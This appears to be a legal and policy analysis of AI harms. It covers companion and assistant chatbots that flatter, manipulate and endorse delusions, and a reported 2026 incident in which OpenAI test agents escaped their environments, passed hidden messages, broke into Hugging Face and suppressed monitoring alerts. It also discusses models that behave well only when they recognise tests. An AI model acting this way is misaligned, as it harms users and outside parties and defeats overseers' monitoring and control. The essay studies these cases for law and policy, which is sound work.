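For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions begged for love, started unwanted sexual exchanges and baited users into arguments, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample was small and recruited online, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

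### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After 300 messages, a request that would look alarming in a new chat may look like the next step in a story.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected a single reply and had another model judge it. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

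An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about four percentage points, and of replies that built up a personal relationship by about six, even after the researchers adjusted for bad replies already in the conversation, which the models might have been copying. Sycophancy did not clearly increase with conversation length. Part of the explanation may be that a long conversation gives a model more material with which to justify such replies. In one test involving a supposedly conscious AI, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive.

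A person's warning signs can also be scattered through a conversation about other things. In a November study, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined this problem separately from conversation length. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London on nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of concern. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five warning signs in passing. In the depression scenarios, these include poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from other people.

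In one version, all five signs appear in the user's 21st message. In the other, they appear one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers rated the reply to the 21st message on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. They checked whether the reply reached the level that two of the support workers both expected. The table shows how often each model's replies reached that level. The study included more than 7,400 conversations, some of them controls with no warning signs.

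| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost as much when the signs were spread out, so the drop is hard to defend as a sensible response to weaker evidence. But their standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, and often fell short because the support workers wanted something firmer. The ratings also cover only the last reply, so a model that urged the user to see a doctor at message 16 would get no credit for it at message 21.

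A Claude model rated the replies and may have favored the Claude models, which scored best. However, one researcher rated 80 replies without seeing which version they came from, and her ratings agreed closely with the model's. A bigger limitation is that the team tested the models through an API, without the instructions, filters and memory that consumer apps add. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) had announced updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. The API results can't show how well those updates work in the app.

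### Measuring manipulation and dependence

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark for manipulation by general-purpose models. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, and found the behaviour in 48% of replies on average. Sycophancy appeared in 13% of replies to the prompts meant to provoke it, while 77% of replies in the user-retention tests encouraged a sense of friendship, for example by answering as if the chatbot were human. The prompts were adversarial and each test was a single exchange, so these figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

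A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tested ten recent models in six-turn conversations with simulated users. The models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested in 53.1% of conversations. On emotional dependence the figure was only 35.0%, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 59.7%. The models avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting the user to keep talking in 1.7%. The last figure is so low that the test may be counting ordinary offers of further help as invitations.

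Across all the harms, individual models' scores ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%. A plaintiff could cite this gap to argue that the developer of a low-scoring model could have done better. The developer could challenge the scores because an AI judge assigned them. The judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases that allowed a comparison, but on some criteria, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% of the time.

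The experts' disagreement reflects a problem that any statute on dependence would have. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that someone relies too much on a factual answer if they accept it when it is wrong, but that there is no equivalent test for emotional support. The paper proposes looking for certain qualities in the conversation, such as whether the reliance has become compulsive or exclusive, instead of trying to decide how much support is too much. Legislators could borrow this idea, because a tester with a transcript can check whether a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in friends more easily than whether it fostered "excessive" dependence.

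### An adult whose assistant endorses a delusion

The conversations in *DelusionEval* came from a larger collection that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The collection contains 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and all 19 logs contain signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Because the researchers sought out people who reported harm, the logs can't show how common such cases are, but they show how these cases develop.

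Suppose a 38-year-old engineer starts using a general-purpose assistant for spreadsheets. One evening he mentions an idea about gravity, and the assistant calls it promising. Over the next six weeks it tells him that the idea is historic, that working with him has made it conscious, and that his wife doubts him because she can't follow the mathematics. He stops sleeping, spends the couple's savings on equipment and is hospitalised with psychosis, all without ever mentioning suicide.

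An age-appropriate design code covers this assistant because children are likely to use it, but the code's duties are meant to protect children. The engineer benefits only if the developer skips age checks and gives everyone the children's settings. The assistant's memory would then probably be off by default. That might have helped, since OpenAI found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

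Some companion-chatbot laws protect adults, but California's crisis protocol would not apply to someone who never mentions suicide or self-harm. New York's law, as Fraser and colleagues describe it, requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The reminder would hardly help a man who believes he has awakened a conscious machine. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for purposes such as research or efficiency, so it may not cover a general assistant.

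Britain's Online Safety Act protects adults mainly from illegal content, as would the duties that ministers propose to add, but telling a man that he is a genius is legal. One man's illness would not count as a systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act. An open-ended duty of care, like the one Fraser and colleagues want, would fit his case much better.

Product liability is the engineer's best legal option. In October, Tech Justice Law filed suits for two people, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Both are recovering. Like them, the engineer has an injury, and he has medical records and a log of every message. The developer will argue that the engineer would have fallen ill anyway, and in many states the engineer must also identify a safer design.

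The replay method from *DelusionEval* could help with the design question. In those tests, GPT-4o gave delusion-linked replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. If the engineer had used GPT-4o in April 2025, the large gap between it and GPT-5.4 would not help, because GPT-5.4 did not exist yet. GPT-4 Turbo did, but GPT-4o's rate was less than double GPT-4 Turbo's, and courts in toxic-chemical cases often use a doubling as the threshold. The rates also measure bad replies, not illness, so an expert could use them only as supporting evidence.

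App-store rules do nothing for him. The store correctly reports that he is an adult, and no further duty follows.

The table applies the five questions to his case, using the British design code, the Online Safety Act, American product liability and negligence law, and the Texas app-store act.

| Tool | Does it cover him? | What triggers the duty? | What must the company do? | How would anyone prove a breach? | What is the remedy? |
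|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | Only if everyone gets the children's settings | Likely use by children | Assess risks to children and set protective defaults | The ICO reads the assessment and checks the settings | Fine or order, but nothing for him |
| Duty-of-care statute | For web-search answers at most | Risk of illegal content | Assess and reduce that risk | Ofcom shows that the assessment or safety systems were inadequate | None, because the flattery was legal |
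| Product liability and negligence | Yes | His injury | Take reasonable care, avoid defects and warn of dangers | Chat log, medical evidence and expert tests | Damages |
| App-store rules | No, because he is an adult | A minor's download or purchase | Check the user's age band and the parent's consent | Records of the store and the developer | None |

### What falls between the tools

If the engineer had mentioned suicide, California's law would have required the assistant to refer him to a crisis service, but not to stop flattering him. Models can get better at discouraging harm without becoming less sycophantic. In the *DelusionEval* tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, yet both were sycophantic about 21% of the time. Peart and colleagues suggest that law may be part of the reason developers concentrate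 on explicit crises. A company can write, test and defend a rule for responding to a statement of suicidal intent, but specifying in advance what to do about five passing remarks is much harder.

The engineer's claim also depends on his illness. If he had come to his senses after two weeks, having suffered only embarrassment and lost sleep, he would probably have no case, because negligence and product-liability law compensate people for injuries. An assistant that falsely says it is conscious, or that it has checked someone's equations, deceives the user whether or not he falls ill. In principle, a model could mislead millions of people in this way without giving any of them a product-liability claim.

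Stricter rules could make things worse for some users, because a company's safest reply may be a refusal. A low score for flattery doesn't mean that a model is helpful. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was the least sycophantic in *DelusionEval*, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant cases. Peart and colleagues cite a British poll in which 66% of people who used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, but 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. About a quarter had turned to a chatbot because of long waits for other support, and a refusal could leave them without help. A model that has learned to look for scattered signs of distress might also interrupt people who mention a single late night. Peart and colleagues therefore want future tests to include harmless conversations.

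Broad consumer-protection law can arguably already deal with some of these problems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an injured user bringing the case, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. Chen and Hiniker give the example of Match Group, a dating company that used deceptive "someone likes you" notices to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. It is now under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A companion app that professes love to keep a customer paying does something fairly similar. Moore and colleagues note in their study of the chat logs that 42 state attorneys general demanded in December 2025 that chatbot developers reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

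Consumer-protection law works best against a false statement that matters to the customer, such as a message saying a human is taking over the conversation. Praise is harder to call false. The FTC could argue that flattery is unfair, but it would have to show that substantial injury is at least likely, that users can't reasonably avoid it and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A developer would point out that 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. The FTC could answer that people can't weigh an effect that takes weeks to appear.

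Negligence law can also fill part of the gap, because the standard of reasonable care can rise as developers learn more. The engineer's lawyers could ask why the company hadn't tested for sycophancy when OpenAI had publicly promised to do so in 2025. A jury could treat that promise as evidence of what a careful developer does, even though it doesn't bind other developers. The engineer's wife would have a much weaker claim for her share of the savings, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the company.

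## Agents that harm outsiders and failures inside the developer

The engineer and his wife knew which company's assistant he was using, but when an AI agent breaks into someone else's server, the victim may not know which company's agent it was. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, when agents taking a test inside OpenAI broke in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

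OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, to decide what safeguards they would need. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. According to OpenAI, the test ran without many of the safeguards it uses for its products, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Nobody had told them to attack another company, so this was an alignment failure, not misuse.

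The first signs had appeared two months earlier, in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages. On 26 May, one reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not grasp its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days.

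By 8 July agents were online again. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and over the next few days others got into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a complaint in which the state's attorney general alleges that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

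*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, clusters of servers and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, though Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the agents were unable to make one. OpenAI has correctly said that the events did not affect "OpenAI customer data", but they did affect Hugging Face's customer data.

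Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. According to OpenAI's August post, a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, which they connected with Hugging Face on 20 July before notifying the company. But Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July. In a July statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Most likely, Hugging Face discovered the break-in and OpenAI later discovered that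 its own agents were behind it.

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and brought in outside advisers. Its largest planned training run of the kind involved was still on hold in August. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests like this one. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

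### The incident under the four tools

The table puts the OpenAI test through the five questions, with Britain's Online Safety Act standing in for the duty-of-care statutes.

| Tool | Does it cover the test? | What triggers the duty? | What must the company do? | How would anyone prove a breach? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | No, because the test was not a service that children could use | Likely use by children | Assess risks to children and set protective defaults | The regulator reads an assessment, but OpenAI had no duty to write one | Fine or order, but nothing for Hugging Face |
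| Duty-of-care statute | No, because the test was not a user-to-user, search or pornography service | Risk that users meet illegal content | Assess and reduce that risk | Ofcom shows that the safety systems were inadequate | Fine or order, but nothing for Hugging Face |
| Strict product liability | Probably not, because OpenAI had not supplied the research model to anyone | Injury from a defective product | Avoid defects and warn of dangers | OpenAI's logs and expert tests | Damages, but often not for purely financial loss |
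| App-store rules | No, because there was no app, store or account | A minor's download or purchase | Check age and parental consent | Records of the store and the developer | None that fits |

Amendments could not make design codes or app-store rules work for this purpose. If California removed the words "likely to be accessed by children" from its code, the code still would not cover the test, because nobody outside OpenAI could access it. If the state also removed the requirement of outside access, the company would have to assess how it handled people's data, which has little to do with whether its agents could escape. The app-store acts are even less useful, because all their duties begin with someone's account on a phone or computer.

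Hugging Face may well be a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act, because it lets people upload files that others can find and download. If so, the Act regulates the company that OpenAI's agents attacked but does not cover OpenAI's test.

Ministers' new power to extend the Act comes closer to covering these cases, because it applies to the use of AI services to commit "priority offences" as well as to illegal content. Computer misuse would still have to be added to the list of priority offences, which is a small change. The definition of an "AI service" would also have to include a model that a developer is testing in private. That is a much bigger change, because it would extend a law about services to research and development.

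An open-ended duty of care is the easiest of these laws to amend. The versions that Nonnecke and Fraser and colleagues propose protect children or users, but a legislature could extend the duty to anyone whom the testing or use of a model foreseeably harms. This change would take only a few words and would cover Hugging Face. It would also largely restate negligence law, except that a regulator could act when the victim prefers not to sue.

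Strict product liability can protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, but it applies to companies that supply products. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a pedestrian, she can sue over how the company ran the test, but the company hasn't sold anyone a defective car. Hugging Face might have a slightly stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, another model whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data, if customers could already buy that model. OpenAI would answer that it tested a version with reduced safeguards, not the one it sold.

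Congress could deal with this in the AI LEAD Act by defining a product to include a model that its developer uses internally. The amendment would be short, but Hugging Face would still face limits on recovering purely financial losses. The European directive would need more extensive changes, because it applies to products that companies put on the market and excludes claims by businesses.

### What negligence and trespass add

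A negligence claim requires neither a product nor a user. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty, acted carelessly and caused damage that the law compensates.

Carelessness may be the easiest of these to show. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company also restarted the tests days after the July outage. OpenAI could argue that the people who decided to restart them did not know what the other team had seen in May, but courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

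OpenAI says it removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them, which is reasonable. That explanation is less convincing for monitoring, because software that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff does not stop the company from measuring the agent's ability. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not this test. It says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with what it learned from the incident. Even so, a jury could conclude that a careful developer would have used the monitor it had at the time.

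Damage is harder to establish because Hugging Face's losses are mainly financial. It had to investigate, replace credentials and reassure customers, and California's courts are reluctant to award damages for financial loss alone. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the surrounding area, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show that the agents had altered or destroyed data, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. OpenAI could also argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security contributed to the loss.

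Courts apply a form of strict liability unrelated to products to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A plaintiff could compare a test of hacking ability to blasting, since the developer deliberately runs something dangerous near other people's property. The comparison is attractive, but no court appears to have accepted it. The doctrine also normally covers injury to people or damage to property, so it would run into the same problem with financial loss.

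The tort of trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, can apply to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee's unwanted emails were not a trespass because they did not damage Intel's computers or impair their operation. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers, so Hugging Face would have a stronger case on interference than Intel had. But trespass requires an intentional act, and although OpenAI intentionally ran a test, nobody there seems to have intended the agents to access Hugging Face's systems.

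### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does

Hacking laws are the most natural fit, but they have the same difficulty with intent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it unlawful to obtain information by "intentionally" accessing a protected computer without authorisation. The Act is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it if they have at least $5,000 in losses, including the cost of investigating the break-in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act likewise requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

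The first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the American act came on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from the site. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can shut out another company even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

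The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The court reasoned that when someone gives the agent a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either the federal act or California's equivalent. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also noted that the statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and held that an AI agent is not a person in the ordinary meaning of those words, so it cannot have the necessary intent.

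The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts before it. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the case now returns to the trial court. The judges observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do.

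In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents, with no customer in between. If the person who sets an agent its task is the one who accesses the computer, that person was an OpenAI employee. This might make OpenAI easier to hold responsible than Perplexity, but a court could still find that nobody intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers. The agents can't have intent under the ruling, and the employees seem to have had none, since they hadn't asked the agents to go to Hugging Face. Perplexity's customers, by contrast, had asked its assistant to go to Amazon.

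*Amazon v. Perplexity* did not have to deal with that possibility, and it leaves open whether a court may attribute an agent's written reasoning to the company that runs it. In OpenAI's logs, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If an employee had written that, prosecutors would treat it as strong evidence of knowledge. It is also unclear how much a company has to know about its agents in advance. A developer that expects its agents to break into some outside system has not chosen a target, but it is in a worse position than one taken by surprise, and few developers can plausibly claim surprise after July 2026.

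### Who has sued

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). No criminal charge appears to have followed, and the FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

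The first suit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit whose systems the agents never accessed. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The wording about causing access suits an agent better than the federal law's wording does.

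LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This should stop OpenAI from simply blaming its agents, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues in its complaint that the company knew its agents were running out of control. The evidence for that looks good for OpenAI's own network, but whether it also shows that OpenAI knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's network is much less certain.

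LASST must also show its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about diverted staff time in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). LASST wants court orders and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

State governments have also acted against OpenAI. In August, fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In late September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, in the suit it had filed in June. California filed its own suit on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay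 to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments".

California's complaint avoids most of the gaps described so far. In one claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. For this claim, the state needs to prove that OpenAI made a deceptive statement, not that there was an intentional break-in. But the approach depends on what a company has chosen to say, so a developer that promised nothing about its testing would be much harder to accuse of deception.

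The other claim is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state bases it on the risk to infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Nuisance can therefore cover danger as well as completed harm, and it fits an unsafe testing programme better than the other older doctrines do. Its limits are unsettled. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant for claims about products.

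OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Being singled out is a weak defence, even if the complaint is fair, because a company can be negligent in the same way as its competitors. No court has yet ruled on the merits of either California case.

### A malicious contribution that harms nobody

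An agent can target outsiders without causing them any loss. Suppose a public body is testing a developer's model with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer spots the problem and rejects the code, so nobody is harmed.

One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The testers could check this by replaying the scenario many times and telling the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked just as often, the excuse would fail.

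The maintainer would have almost no legal claim. They may have lost some time, but negligence law doesn't compensate people for a danger that passed. A claim under computer-misuse law is doubtful too, because open software projects usually invite anyone to submit code, so the submission may have been authorised. There is also more than one possible defendant, since the developer trained the model but the public body ran the test. Neither intended the attack, and a court would have to decide which of them should have prevented it.

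If the developer's next model attacked less often in the same replay, that would be encouraging. But some of the improvement might come from the model being better at recognising tests, and the attack rate alone would not show how much.

### Failures that have injured nobody

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may be dangerous even if it has injured no one, because the developer uses test results to decide whether the model is safe to release. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. If the developer runs 10,000 tests and the model recognises them all, the forbidden action has a 90% chance of never appearing. After release, the model would take that action about 1,000 times in a million ordinary tasks.

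A lawsuit can't begin at the testing stage, because there is no plaintiff and no damage, and the evidence consists of records that the developer has no duty to show anyone. By 1 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission for five weeks and had taken administrator control of one of the company's own servers. Hugging Face had lost nothing, so it could not have sued for damages even if someone at OpenAI had told it what had happened. The server belonged to OpenAI, so there was no outside owner to sue over it either.

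Other failures may stay inside the developer. According to Boone, California notes in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A missing alert does not itself harm outsiders, but the next time an agent attacks someone, staff may not find out in time to stop it.

Defenders of liability can answer that the threat of a lawsuit influences companies long before anyone sues. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of a break-in that would cost it $50 million in damages, and better testing would reduce the chance to 3%. The testing saves $3.5 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money should be willing to spend $2 million on it. Liability has an advantage over a fixed list of required tests because it gives the developer a reason to look for any failure that could end in a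 large judgment, without a regulator having to know which failure to look for.

The argument depends on victims suing and winning. If only half of them do, the same testing saves $1.75 million, which is less than its $2 million cost. Victims who never learn whose agent attacked them can't sue, and those with purely financial losses may not win. Hugging Face knew whom to blame but did not sue. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker still when a developer has limited assets, because it can't pay more than it has.

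Liability can also make testing risky for a developer, because plaintiffs can use what it finds, as in *Garcia*. But a jury can hold a failure to test against the developer. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how well known the danger is. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer that failed to check whether its agents could leave a test environment would look careless, so the threat of liability should now encourage that check. If outsiders haven't heard of a tendency, the developer may reasonably expect that no jury will ever ask why it didn't test for it, unless the law also requires it to report such incidents.

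## What a court or regulator can order a developer to do

A court can order a developer that loses a case to change its product as well as pay. It does this by injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The two sides can also agree on terms and ask the court to enter them as a consent judgment, which it can enforce like any other order. Regulators such as Ofcom and the Federal Trade Commission can demand changes as well as fines. The most detailed example so far comes from social media, where Meta settled with most American states in August 2026.

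### Meta's settlement with the states

The states had accused Meta of drawing young people into compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. They settled less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, the day the parties asked her to, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The Daily Journal reports that she first questioned the lawyers about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts.

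The states announced a payment of up to $17.1 billion over ten years, while Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. The difference is probably a separate deal with Texas, worth more than $1 billion, which JURIST includes in its total. PPC Land added up the payments in the agreement's exhibits and found that about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. The guaranteed instalments come to roughly $1.17 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

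Meta must pay the remaining $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent time limits, and those with annual profits above $10 billion also owe the states comparable sums. The profit threshold may be why Meta (2026) called only on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

The agreement limits teenagers by default to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more don't count towards the limit. Meta must also block the apps from midnight to 6am, interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use, hide like counts and offer a feed in chronological order. Only a supervising parent can loosen the time limit. If all three rivals adopt equivalent rules, the limit tightens to an hour per app and the night block starts at 10pm. JURIST reports that most obligations last ten years, but PPC Land reports that the two-hour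 limit and the midnight block last only five unless the rivals adopt equivalent rules.

The agreement also requires Meta to sort its users by age within a year. If Meta licenses age-checking software from another company, the software may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. The auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta, but Meta must produce a plan to fix any serious weakness. The public will get summaries of the auditor's reports, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes one researcher's complaint that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

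Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement does not address infinite scroll. New Mexico, which had already won a jury trial against Meta, did not join the settlement. Its attorney general told Fortune that the deal falls short of what his state had won alone (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

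Neither PPC Land nor Bansal and Hendrix describe any term about how Meta's AI chatbots talk to teenagers. Time with a chatbot inside Instagram might not count toward the two-hour limit if Meta can class it as messaging. The agreement also excludes chatbots from its definition of a new competitor, so even a chatbot that took up much of teenagers' evenings would not count as a rival that has to adopt the same limits. The states kept the right to pursue other Meta products and practices named in a letter not attached to the judgment, so they may still be able to bring a separate case.

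### Which terms would carry over to an AI assistant

| Term in the Meta settlement | Counterpart for an assistant | What the counterpart leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit and pauses | Daily limit, or a cap on the length of one conversation | Everything the model writes before the limit |
| Night block | The same | Daytime conversations |
| Feed without personalisation | Memory off by default | Flattery within a single conversation |
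| Parental controls | The same | Adults, and teenagers without an involved parent |
| Age assurance | The same | How the model treats users of any age |
| Independent audit | Audit that also tests the model | Any behaviour the tests don't measure |
| Hidden like counts | None | Not applicable |
| Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters | None for text; possibly a rule for image tools | Not applicable |

The settlement is a weaker template for AI assistants than it looks, even though most of its terms have a counterpart. Time spent is a reasonable measure of harm when the complaint is compulsive use, but an assistant can do harm in ten minutes. A time limit for teenagers would also not protect adults, who were involved in some of the worst documented conversations. Zane Shamblin, for example, was 23 when he had his last exchange with ChatGPT, which lasted four hours.

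A cap on the length of each conversation, for users of every age, would be more useful than a daily limit. In replay tests by Moore and colleagues, 350 extra messages raised models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, so a cap might remove about a quarter of those failures. The rest come from how the model behaves in conversations of any length, and the Meta settlement contains nothing like an order to change that behavior.

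In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of options for social media and chatbot cases, based on a review of nearly 100 settlements and court orders covering tobacco, opioids, e-cigarettes, policing and technology. One of the three organisations behind the framework, Tech Justice Law, represents families suing chatbot companies. They sort remedies into those that prevent harm, those that give users tools to respond to it, and those that change how the company makes decisions. They doubt that damages alone will change much, because the companies can absorb the cost. They also leave out two of the most common terms in past settlements. Requiring users' consent doesn't help much when people click through every box they see, and annual staff training hasn't been shown to change how companies design products.

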